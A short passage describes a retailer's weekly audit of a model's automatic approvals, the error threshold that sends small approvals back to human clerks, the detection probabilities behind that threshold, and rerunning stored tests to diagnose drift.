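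After launch, senior staff read 100 of the automatic approvals each week. If six or more are wrong, the retailer returns small approvals to the clerks. At the trial's error rate of 2%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the rate rose to 6%, the check would have about a 55% chance of catching it in the first week and an 80% chance within two weeks. While the clerks handle small approvals, the retailer can rerun the stored tests to find out whether the model, the customers or the policy has changed.
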